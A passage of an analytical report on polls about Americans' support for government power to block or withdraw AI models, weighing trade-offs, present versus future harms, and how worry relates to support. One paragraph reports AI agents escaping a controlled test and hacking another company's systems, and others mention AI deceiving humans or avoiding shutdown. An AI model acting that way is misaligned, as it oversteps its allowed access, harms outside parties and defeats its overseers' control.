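People care about competition with China, which sceptics of regulation often expect to change minds, but they care more about safety. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them also chose to keep the rules even if that meant slower development. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Verasight found that 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 25% about the country falling behind China.

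Voters do put national advantage first when the alternative is less popular. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters which goal they put first, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. A government that called withdrawing a model a gift to China might therefore persuade more people than a company that complained about lost innovation. The Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that the government's argument would still start with much less support than restriction has.

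People stop short of the most drastic measure, whatever the trade-off. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Likewise, most voters in the institute's pairings chose a more moderate option over the ban. Support for a stop can rise when the question attaches a condition. About a week later, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Both questions are about AI development as a whole. Someone who doesn't want AI development to stop can consistently want one dangerous model kept off the market, so the preference for slowing over stopping is poor evidence that people oppose a power to block individual models.

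### What people decide after hearing both sides

A short clause such as "even if it means developing AI more slowly" gives respondents little to consider and no opposing arguments. The University of Maryland's 2025 consultation gave them more. Its respondents, who came from opt-in panels, spent about 20 minutes on the survey, reading a briefing and rating arguments for and against the proposals before giving a verdict.

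The main proposal in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Each new program would have to pass tests run by the government or by an independent body the government had verified. In the questionnaire's words, a program that failed "would not be approved for general use". The proposal is therefore a way of blocking release, and unlike most poll questions, it states what happens if a program fails.

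Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternation. The opposing arguments included claims that companies would pass the expense of testing on to consumers, that the country could lose out on benefits, and that federal officials could work their own political bias into the tests. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each supporting argument. The opposing argument that convinced the most people was the one about officials' power. After reading all ten, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

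At least 53% of respondents must have been convinced by arguments on both sides, since 84% found one argument for testing convincing and 69% found one against it convincing. Some of this overlap probably comes from the habit of agreeing with whatever is on the screen. But between 33% and 47% called each supporting argument "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for the opposing ones. Many people seem to have accepted that testing has costs and still thought it worth having.

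Support was a little less enthusiastic than the 79% majority suggests. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least nine percentage points of that majority came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. The survey had no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so we can't tell how many minds the arguments changed.

Support has held steady since the Program for Public Consultation first asked about it. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support was 81% in 2024 and that experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the briefings and arguments. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports 78% support among 2,509 adults in February 2026.

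The consultation also provides some evidence against the claim that support comes from ignorance. Before the briefing, 31% of respondents had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Independents had heard the least (46% little or nothing) and were the least supportive, with 63% in favour, compared with 81% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans. Support was 75% among people with no education beyond high school and 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. These groups differ in many other ways, but if support came from ignorance, it should be higher among people who had heard less about AI or had less education.

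The result doesn't fully apply to frontier models. Most people can imagine a program wrongly refusing them a loan, and they would lose little if that program were restricted. A model that writes, codes and answers questions for millions of people offers them more, and its danger is harder to imagine.

The consultation's proposal for programs already in use was gentler. The government could audit them and require companies to fix any that failed and distribute the corrected version. This got 78% support, nearly the same as testing before release. The proposal did not include withdrawing the program in the meantime, so its supporters did not have to consider losing access to it.

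### Losing a tool one already uses

Support for restrictions holds when the trade-off is slower progress, lost leadership or less innovation, at least as pollsters have described them. These would affect the country or companies, and a respondent can accept them without expecting to notice any immediate difference. None of the trade-off questions involves giving up a product that respondents rely on, and neither does any of the AI Policy Institute's 35 questions, although several describe objections to regulation at length.

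Losing access to an AI model could affect many people. In Verasight's survey, 49% of adults used AI tools at least a few times a week, half agreed that AI had made their daily life easier, and 24% never used it. The number affected would depend on the model. Among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 46% had used Google Gemini in the previous 30 days and 45% had used ChatGPT, but no other product exceeded 20%. An order against Gemini or ChatGPT would therefore affect a large share of American households, but the public would mainly hear about orders against most other models in the news.

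Some evidence suggests that users would be less willing. Gallup found that 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, and trust was higher among people who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. In the institute's survey, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least concerned about AI, and only 50% preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

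Verasight's figures suggest that AI use may have only a small effect on support. About a third of adults under 50 used AI at least once a day, compared with a fifth of those aged 65 and over. Yet 80% of people under 30 and 77% of those aged 30 to 49 supported the power to block a risky release, compared with 84% of the oldest group. But age is a crude measure of AI use, and the question was about models that nobody had started using.

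How much users lose when a model is restricted also depends on what alternatives remain. Someone who can open a rival chatbot or go back to last year's version loses a few minutes, while a business that has built its software around the model may lose weeks of work. A pollster could measure how much alternatives affect support by asking regular users of a named product whether the government should be able to switch it off, after telling half of them that a similar product would stay available.

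## How people judge today's models and the ones they expect

How much people would mind losing a model depends partly on how harmful they think it is. A person can also be relaxed about today's chatbots but dread future models. Three positions are common, and each supports a different kind of restriction.

Some people think today's models should stay available because they are harmless, or useful enough to make up for any harm. Sceptics of regulation, as the AI Policy Institute describes them, argue that AI already speeds up drug discovery, gives more people access to legal and medical expertise, and lets small businesses work at a scale once reserved for large firms. People who hold this view have no reason to want current models withdrawn, but they could still support limits on future ones. They could even back a ban on anything more powerful than today's models, because it would take away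 nothing they already have.

Others think today's models already do harm, mainly because people misuse them. The abilities that help researchers find drugs also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. People who hold this view have a reason to restrict models already in use, since limits on future models alone would not stop the harm.

Others find today's models tolerable but think that more dangerous ones are coming. They argue that failures that are manageable now would be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure or design their own successors. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. People who hold this view favour testing models and keeping them on the market unless they cross a threshold set in advance.

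A smaller group thinks the danger is exaggerated, both now and later, and sees no need for any of these restrictions.

### Whether AI does more good than harm

Pollsters have rarely asked people whether today's AI models are dangerous, or when they expect models to become dangerous. The number of people who hold each view therefore has to be inferred, mostly from questions about whether AI as a whole does good or harm. Several of these questions date from spring 2026. Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll on whether AI helps or hurts people's daily lives. The Washington Times (2026) covered an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March, on whether the benefits of AI outweigh its costs. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April what effect AI would have on society.

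| Poll | Subject of the question | Good | Harm | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by Balara | Daily lives, now | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| NBC News, reported by The Washington Times | Benefits against costs, now | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| Verasight, June | Society, now | 41% | 60% | Not offered |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times, September | Society, now | 11% | 39% | 50% |
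| YouGov | Society, in future | 31% | 46% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Daily lives, in future | 34% | 53% | 13% |

In four of the six polls, about a third of respondents gave the favourable answer, so a third is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who think AI is useful on balance. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is much lower, probably because half the sample took no side.

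The unfavourable share varies more. It is just under 40% in the two polls about today's AI where many people took no side. Semafor reports nearly the same share from Bentley University and Gallup, who asked in a 2026 survey whether AI does more harm than good. So about four in ten Americans say AI is harmful now when they can easily avoid taking a side, and more say so when that is harder.

People judge AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In YouGov's survey, 46% expected AI to be bad for society, but only 28% expected it to be bad for their own lives. Half of Verasight's respondents agreed that AI had made their daily life easier, nine points more than said it was good for society. Someone who thinks AI harms society may therefore still want to keep the chatbot they use.

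### Chatbots are more popular than "AI"

All of those questions were about AI in general, which can bring to mind data centres, facial recognition or layoffs. An order to withdraw a model would apply to something much narrower. The best evidence about chatbots comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Of those surveyed, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 56.7.

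That average is probably too high for the country as a whole. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. An Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58% of the public had. About 68% of the Prolific sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. Weekly users scored nearly 19 points higher on the scale than other people of similar age, gender, education and politics. If the same gap exists in the wider public, correcting for the sample's larger share of weekly users lowers the average by about six points and leaves opinion evenly balanced.

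Even so, an even balance is more favorable than most American views of AI. The British survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which used a randomly selected panel, also found more favorable views. Enock and Margetts report that 63% of its respondents thought large language models were beneficial and 47% were concerned about them. The comparison with American polls is loose because the country and the question both differ, but it suggests that polls about "AI" understate how many people would object to losing a particular chatbot.

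Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel from 1 November to 11 December 2025, and asked how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, as did about a third of those who didn't. Combining the two groups gives roughly a quarter of the public. Withdrawing a single model would disrupt fewer people, because the others would still be available.

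Anthropic sells AI models, so it has a stake in the answers. It has also proposed letting governments block or recall dangerous deployments, so its interests don't all favor the same answers. The survey's margin of error is ±0.6 points.

Many heavy users of AI want the government to oversee it. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the public about every harm listed and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI development, yet 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% overall. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users surveyed in August 2026 said they were worried about AI. People who like today's models could accept a good deal of oversight as long as they could keep using those models.

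### What people mean by present harm

A poll finding that four in ten people think AI is harmful now doesn't show that as many think a frontier model is dangerous in the way that would lead a government to withdraw it. Balara reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts American job creation. Anthropic asked its respondents about 20 possible harms, and a majority worried about only three: job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). For each of the other 17, including criminal use and terrorism, a majority said they were not worried.

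Withdrawing a model because it helps hackers would do almost nothing for someone who fears losing her job. It is hard to estimate how many people think today's models are dangerous because of misuse. Anthropic's figures put the share of the public worried about criminal use between a quarter and a half, with the lower bound set by the fact that each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people. Some of them were probably thinking of crimes they expect, and others of crimes that have already happened.

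Verasight asked respondents whether several industries, including AI, do more good or more harm.

| Type of company | More good | About equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

Public opinion of AI companies fell between that of drug makers and that of social media companies. Americans can buy the products of the other industries, so thinking poorly of an industry doesn't mean wanting its products taken off the market.

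People who worry about misuse could also prefer to punish whoever misuses the model. YouGov asked who should be legally responsible if someone uses an AI system to create content that encourages people to harm themselves. Only 19% chose the user alone, while 23% chose the company alone and 51% chose both. For defamatory content, 25% chose the user alone. Most people would therefore hold the company at least partly responsible, but they might want it to pay damages rather than withdraw the model. Legal liability was the most popular answer when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Respondents could choose three answers, and 47% chose liability, while 27% chose slowing AI development for safety.

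### Misuse and loss of control

More respondents worry about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose in September 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In a CBS News poll earlier that month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Anthropic's respondents also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

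The gap nearly disappears when people rate each danger separately. In Verasight's survey, 51% were very concerned about large cyberattacks, 48% about biological or chemical weapons, and 46% about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down. In YouGov's, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons, although a decline of oversight also covers milder problems, such as a bank's software refusing a loan with nobody checking. Quinnipiac's 52% to 33% split therefore reflects which danger people put first, and the two-thirds who didn't choose loss of control may still be concerned about it.

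How much concern polls find depends heavily on how they ask. Verasight asked about one danger at a time and offered three answers, two of which expressed concern. For loss of control, 85% chose one of those two. Anthropic had people go through a long list, flag the harms that concerned them personally and then say how worried they were. Fewer than half were worried about AI going rogue. The surveys were about seven months apart, but a difference this large is probably due more to the format. People may call a danger somewhat concerning when a pollster names it, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

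Today's models already raise concerns about loss of control as well as misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, The Straits Times reported. The public may not know how far such behaviour already goes. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, just under half of adults could correctly say whether AI can already deceive humans, and fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down.

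Restrictions on serving a model to customers can reduce misuse, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were running in the company's own test. People who mainly fear loss of control therefore have more reason to want limits on what developers do inside their own laboratories.

### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Since 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but didn't choose autonomous agents. Some of them may imagine people using AI to cause a catastrophe, so the 73% doesn't measure fear of loss of control alone.

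YouGov got a much lower figure in the spring, when 45% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Another 38% were not very concerned or not concerned, and 18% were not sure. "Could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause the end", and YouGov let people say they were unsure. Opinion may also have moved in the months between the two polls. Quinnipiac's result is good evidence that most people no longer find the idea of AI threatening humanity absurd, but it doesn't show that three-quarters expect it to happen.

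People who think more dangerous models are coming would normally expect more capable ones, but YouGov's results raise some doubt about whether they do. YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, both now and in ten years.

- At creating software, 34% thought AI was better than people now and 37% thought it would be in a decade.
- At scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%.
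- At running a business, they were 12% and 14%.
- The biggest rise for any task was nine points, for diagnosing medical conditions.

In the same survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so. Respondents seem more willing to accept the general idea of superior machines than to expect much change in particular jobs. Many of them may be uneasy about where the technology is going without having a firm forecast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I don't know where it's going to land", the Los Angeles Times reported.

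### Expert-level and superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has the most detailed questions about future systems. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. It described two kinds of system to respondents before asking about each. Expert-level AI would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or doing research from start to finish. Superhuman AI would go well beyond the best humans at almost all mental tasks and could design better versions of itself.

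Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how they thought companies should proceed. It called people "not bought in" if they thought that nobody should ever develop the technology, or that nobody should do so until developers had confirmed it was controllable and safe. It called people "bought in" if they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
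|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |
| Expect that someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Expect that something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |

(The firm's summary puts the "bought in" group for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which doesn't match the 17% in its detailed results.)

The 64% figure for superhuman AI combines two views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, while 34% would allow it after confirmation that it was safe and under control. Like people who favour pre-release review, the second group wants a test, but theirs would have to come before anyone built the system.

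More people objected to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI, but they were only slightly more likely to accept the listed risks as good reasons not to develop it. Between 59% and 64% accepted each risk of expert-level AI as a good reason, compared with 61% to 66% for superhuman AI. Views of the benefits differed more. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI for 83% of people, while no benefit of superhuman AI got above 67%. The comparison is rough because the lists for the two kinds of AI differed, but it suggests that people see less reason to develop superhuman AI than expert-level AI.

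The survey helped shape these views. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published it together with an open statement it had organised against superintelligence. (The institute also donates to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.) Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and included the claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. Few respondents accepted that such a fast transition was likely, so they didn't simply repeat what they had read. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that most people oppose developing human-level AI until somebody proves it safe and controllable. The 56% figure supports this, though not by a wide margin.

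Bryson Gillette asked about the subject again at the end of September 2026, this time in a poll of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. 61% thought humans would keep little or no control if companies built it anyway.

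In that poll, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, nearly twice the share of adults who had wanted a permanent prohibition a year earlier. But the adults in 2025 could also choose to wait for proof of safety, and many of the 58% might accept superintelligence on that condition. When the AI Policy Institute included a similar condition in a statement about AI smarter than humans, 82% of likely voters agreed with it. Across these questions, about three in ten people would rule such systems out for good, and the rest of the opposition could in principle end if the systems passed a convincing test.

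### The off switch

The AI Policy Institute's most popular item was the guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 86% in favour, 6% against and 9% not sure. Support was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans. On another item, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it.

An off switch is closer to a restriction on serving models than a ban on future systems is, because only a system that is already running can be switched off. But people can want the switch to exist without wanting anyone to use it on a particular model. Someone who thinks today's models are harmless can agree without giving anything up, and so can someone who wants to shut them all down tomorrow. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence of how people divide between these positions, and even weaker evidence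 of what they would do if the government switched off a model they liked.

Younger voters were less enthusiastic about the switch, though 74% of those aged 18 to 34 still wanted it. Young people were also less troubled by the most extreme dangers in Verasight's survey, where 34% of those under 30 were very concerned about loss of control, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. But Semafor reports that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, a larger share than among adults overall, and the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times found them more worried about the speed of development than people over 60. Young people seem to be more troubled by what AI is doing now, and older people by the catastrophes it might cause.

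### Tolerable now, worse later

Many people who like what AI does now are uneasy about where it could lead. In Verasight's survey, 41% of adults thought AI was having a positive impact on society, and 85% were at least somewhat concerned about systems that humans can no longer control. At least 26% of adults, or nearly two-thirds of those who saw a positive impact, must therefore have given both answers. Nobody has published an exact count of the people who accept today's models but fear the next ones.

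This minimum includes people who were only mildly concerned. If we count only the 46% who were very concerned, the two groups might not overlap at all. The question about control also mentioned no date, so some respondents may have thought that such systems already existed. A person could also find today's models tolerable without thinking that AI is good for society, and counting such people would make the group larger. It seems fair to conclude that at least a quarter of Americans have a good opinion of AI today but also some fear of losing control of it, though nobody knows how strongly they feel about it.

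Some people would accept a limit on dangerous models in principle but think the models they use are not dangerous yet. Their reaction is probably the hardest to predict when a government withdraws a real model, because their support would depend on whether the government convinced them that this particular model was dangerous.

### People who think the danger is exaggerated

Surveys don't directly measure how many people think every danger is exaggerated, now or in the future, but their results suggest an upper limit. Such people would presumably be "not at all concerned" about each item on Verasight's list. Only 10% gave that answer about cyberattacks, 13% about biological or chemical weapons and 15% about loss of control, so at most 10% can have given it for all three. In Quinnipiac's poll, 11% were not concerned at all about human survival. When asked whether humans or AI agents worried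 them more, 2% said there would be no harm to humanity, although that wasn't one of the two choices offered.

A looser definition makes the group bigger. People can think the danger is overblown and still call themselves "somewhat concerned", or dismiss extinction while taking online fraud seriously. The 16% whom Bryson Gillette counted as "bought in" on superhuman AI are a different group. They want companies to build it, perhaps because they believe the benefits are worth a real danger. Since 47% of them leaned Republican, some may care most about keeping ahead of other countries.

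## Whether people who see more danger support more restriction

Most people fear at least one danger from AI, so their support for restriction may simply come from fear. If it does, support could shrink as people get used to the technology and grow after a serious accident. That idea contains three separate claims:

- Worried people support restriction more than other people do.
- People who aren't worried oppose restriction.
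- Making people more worried makes them more supportive.

Suppose 90% of worried people and 70% of everyone else would let the government block a dangerous model. Worried people would be more supportive, but most of the others would support it too. The gap also wouldn't show that worry causes support. Someone who distrusts technology companies might both worry about their products and want the government to control them, and would still want government control if the worry passed.

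### Concern and support by age

Verasight's June survey shows how support for the power to block a risky release and concern about loss of control each vary by age, but not how support varies with concern.

| Age | Very concerned about loss of control | Strongly support the power to block | Support it, strongly or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 34% | 41% | 80% |
| 30–49 | 43% | 40% | 77% |
| 50–64 | 52% | 47% | 82% |
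| 65 and over | 56% | 52% | 84% |

The share who are very concerned is 22 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, while strong support for blocking is 11 points higher and total support only four. Worry seems to be linked more to how strongly people support blocking than to whether they support it.

Verasight doesn't publish the size of each age group. If the groups were about equal, chance alone could produce a gap between two of them of about eight points when the shares are near 50%, and about six points when they are near 80%. So the rises in concern and strong support are probably real, but the rise in total support may be due to chance.

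Verasight's other two proposals fit this pattern less well. Total support for making companies publish their safety tests rises from 83% in the youngest group to 96% in the oldest, and total support for independent review rises from 84% to 94%. The proposals may differ because only the blocking proposal gives the government a power. People under 30 were the most willing to give the government the final say in safety disputes, which could offset their lower concern.

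Patterns across groups can also mislead about individuals. Among people under 30, the 34% who were very concerned and the 41% who strongly supported blocking could be different people, because the two shares add up to only 75%. Among those aged 65 and over, the two shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of that group must have given both answers.

### How many less worried people must support blocking

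Verasight's totals imply that most of the less worried people also supported blocking. Overall, 81% of the sample supported the power to block, and 46% were very concerned about loss of control. Even if every very concerned person supported it, they would account for only 46 of the 81 points. The other 35 must come from the 54% who were somewhat concerned or not concerned at all, so at least 35/54 of that group, or about 65%, supported blocking.

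If a share *s* of people support a policy and a share *w* are worried, at least (*s* − *w*)/(1 − *w*) of the people who aren't worried must support it.

Sampling error doesn't change the conclusion. Even if support were lower and concern higher by the full 2.8-point margin, at least 57% of the less worried would still support restriction. The missing "not sure" option is a bigger problem. If offering it lowered support below 73%, the calculation would no longer guarantee that most of the less worried support restriction.

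Most of the less worried respondents were still somewhat concerned. The somewhat concerned made up 39% of the sample. Even if everyone in the other 61% supported restriction, somewhat concerned supporters must have made up at least 20% of the sample, which is only about half of their group.

Based on the totals alone, support for blocking among the 15% who were not concerned at all could be anything from 0% to 100%. It could be 0% because the 85% who had some concern are numerous enough to supply all the support, and the 19% who opposed blocking are numerous enough to include every unconcerned person. A poll's totals can rule out that every unconcerned person was opposed only if there are fewer opponents than unconcerned people.

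The AI Policy Institute's survey of the same month meets that condition. In it, 18% of likely voters said the growth of AI made them more excited than concerned. Only 6% of all respondents disagreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, so at most a third of the excited voters disagreed. Only 8% preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, so at most 44% of the excited voters did. An off switch is easy to accept, and a person can be excited about AI and still worry about it. But the claim that people who aren't worried oppose restriction looks wrong for measures this broad.

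This arithmetic doesn't show that worried people are more supportive. Verasight's totals imply that at least 59% of the very concerned supported blocking, but the minimum they imply for everyone else is higher. It would be surprising if less worried people were more supportive, but only a crosstab of the two answers could rule that out.

### Younger voters and milder options

The institute's age results suggest that worry can affect which policy people choose. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Only 50% of the youngest group chose required review over voluntary review, 15 points below voters as a whole. That gap is much bigger than the one Verasight found between age groups on blocking.

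The milder alternative and the "not sure" option probably explain part of the difference. On the institute's agree-or-disagree statements, young voters were closer to the overall result. Among them, 77% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of AI, compared with 84% overall.

Among voters aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted an off switch and 41% were mainly concerned. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 56% of those who weren't mainly concerned must have wanted the switch. The minimum for required review is only 15%, which shows how much the question matters. Less worried people may want some protection but settle for a lighter form when a pollster offers one.

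Age is also an unreliable proxy for worry, because the relationship between the two changes with the question. The Los Angeles Times reported that younger people were more worried about the speed of AI development. In an Axios Harris poll cited in the Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% preferred companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. The share was 91% among baby boomers and 74% among Generation Z, but only 63% among millennials, who are between them in age. Verasight's 30-to-49 group, which roughly matches the millennials, was likewise the least supportive of blocking. It also had the largest shares of people who used AI several times a day (23%) and who weren't concerned at all about loss of control (19%). AI use may matter here as much as age.

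### Favouring a pause without much worry

An older poll by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, compared individuals' answers. It surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, soon after some technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. Rethink Priorities recruited the respondents through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. Its question mentioned the letter and added that other technology leaders disagreed.

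An estimated 51% favoured a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Yet 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. In their daily lives, 72% said they worried little or not at all about its negative effects.

At least 23% of adults must therefore have supported a pause while worrying little or not at all (the 51% who supported it minus the 28% who worried more). At least 20% supported it without expecting more harm than good from AI. At least 23% of adults, or nearly half of those who expected a net benefit, did not oppose the pause, so expecting a net benefit didn't automatically turn people against it. The totals don't quite prove that anyone who expected a net benefit supported the pause, because the 52% of adults who gave other answers about good and harm could account for all the support.

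When Rethink Priorities modelled the answers together, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm, worried more or thought that AI could cause human extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. A milder proposal, for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, had 70% support. People who expected net benefit were still more likely to oppose it, but the links with worry and with the belief that AI could cause extinction were not robust. Worry seems to have mattered more for the stricter measure.

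Belief in a particular danger didn't always go with support for restriction either. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, although belief that AI might cause extinction fell with age. Women were more supportive than men but more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Many of these supporters must have had something in mind other than extinction caused by a superhuman AI.

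### Perceived risk in academic studies

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied how perceived risk relates to the kind of regulation people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 from each country. Respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

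The researchers first asked whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society, and how predictable its consequences were. They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- It aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
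- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. The features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed the choice. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first than if it put innovation first. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect.

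People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. People who found its consequences unpredictable and people who expected it to affect them badly also preferred safety more strongly. This supports the claim that worried people want more protection, and respondents had to weigh safety against a competing goal. But "safety" in the experiment meant the aim of a regulation, and a regulation with that aim might require testing or training without taking a model off the market.

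A separate analysis used a seven-point scale to measure agreement that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than otherwise similar people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People in the middle scored 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity, so support did not rise steadily with perceived risk. Some of them may have picked the middle of both scales without much thought, since about 39% of all respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check. People with a clear view of AI, good or bad, may also be more likely to have noticed a need for rules.

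In the same analysis, people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those aged 18 to 34 who perceived the same level of risk. That is nearly as large as the difference between seeing a risk and seeing an opportunity, so older people's stronger support in American polls may not come mainly from worry about AI.

An earlier German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), found that fear had little to do with whether people wanted rules and more to do with how strict they wanted them to be. The study used June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others and estimates how the rest change when one answer is fixed. In this model, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI.

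Fear that AI would become uncontrollable influenced what people thought of the European Union's planned AI rules, and that view in turn influenced whether they wanted legal requirements at all. Among those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough. Among those who strongly disagreed, 17% did. If fear affected support only through views of the EU rules, the model's figures would imply that 91% of the most fearful and 88% of the least fearful wanted legal requirements. (Only 23% had heard of the EU rules, so many of these opinions about strictness were probably formed on the spot.)

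Cremaschi and colleagues report a starker contrast, with fear explaining 87.7% of the variance in views of the EU rules and 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The first figure can't be a share of all the variation between people, because the probabilities they publish imply that fear accounts for about a tenth of it at most. The percentages are better treated as a ranking of influences, which fits the Verasight and Rethink Priorities results. When nearly everyone accepts a basic safeguard, worry can make little difference to total support, and its effect appears in how far people want restrictions to go.

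### Whether more worry would produce more support

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment can't show that making people more worried about AI would make them more supportive of regulation. The researchers randomly varied the proposals, but not how worried respondents were. People who see AI as a risk may differ from others in many ways that also affect their view of regulation. Already wanting rules could also lead someone to describe AI as dangerous.

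Earlier research gives some indirect reasons to expect an effect. Cremaschi and colleagues write in their literature review that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination by automated systems, but they don't say by how much. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where studies found that opinion on regulation was highly sensitive to perceived risk and prominent events. They expect views on AI to change too as people experience its effects.

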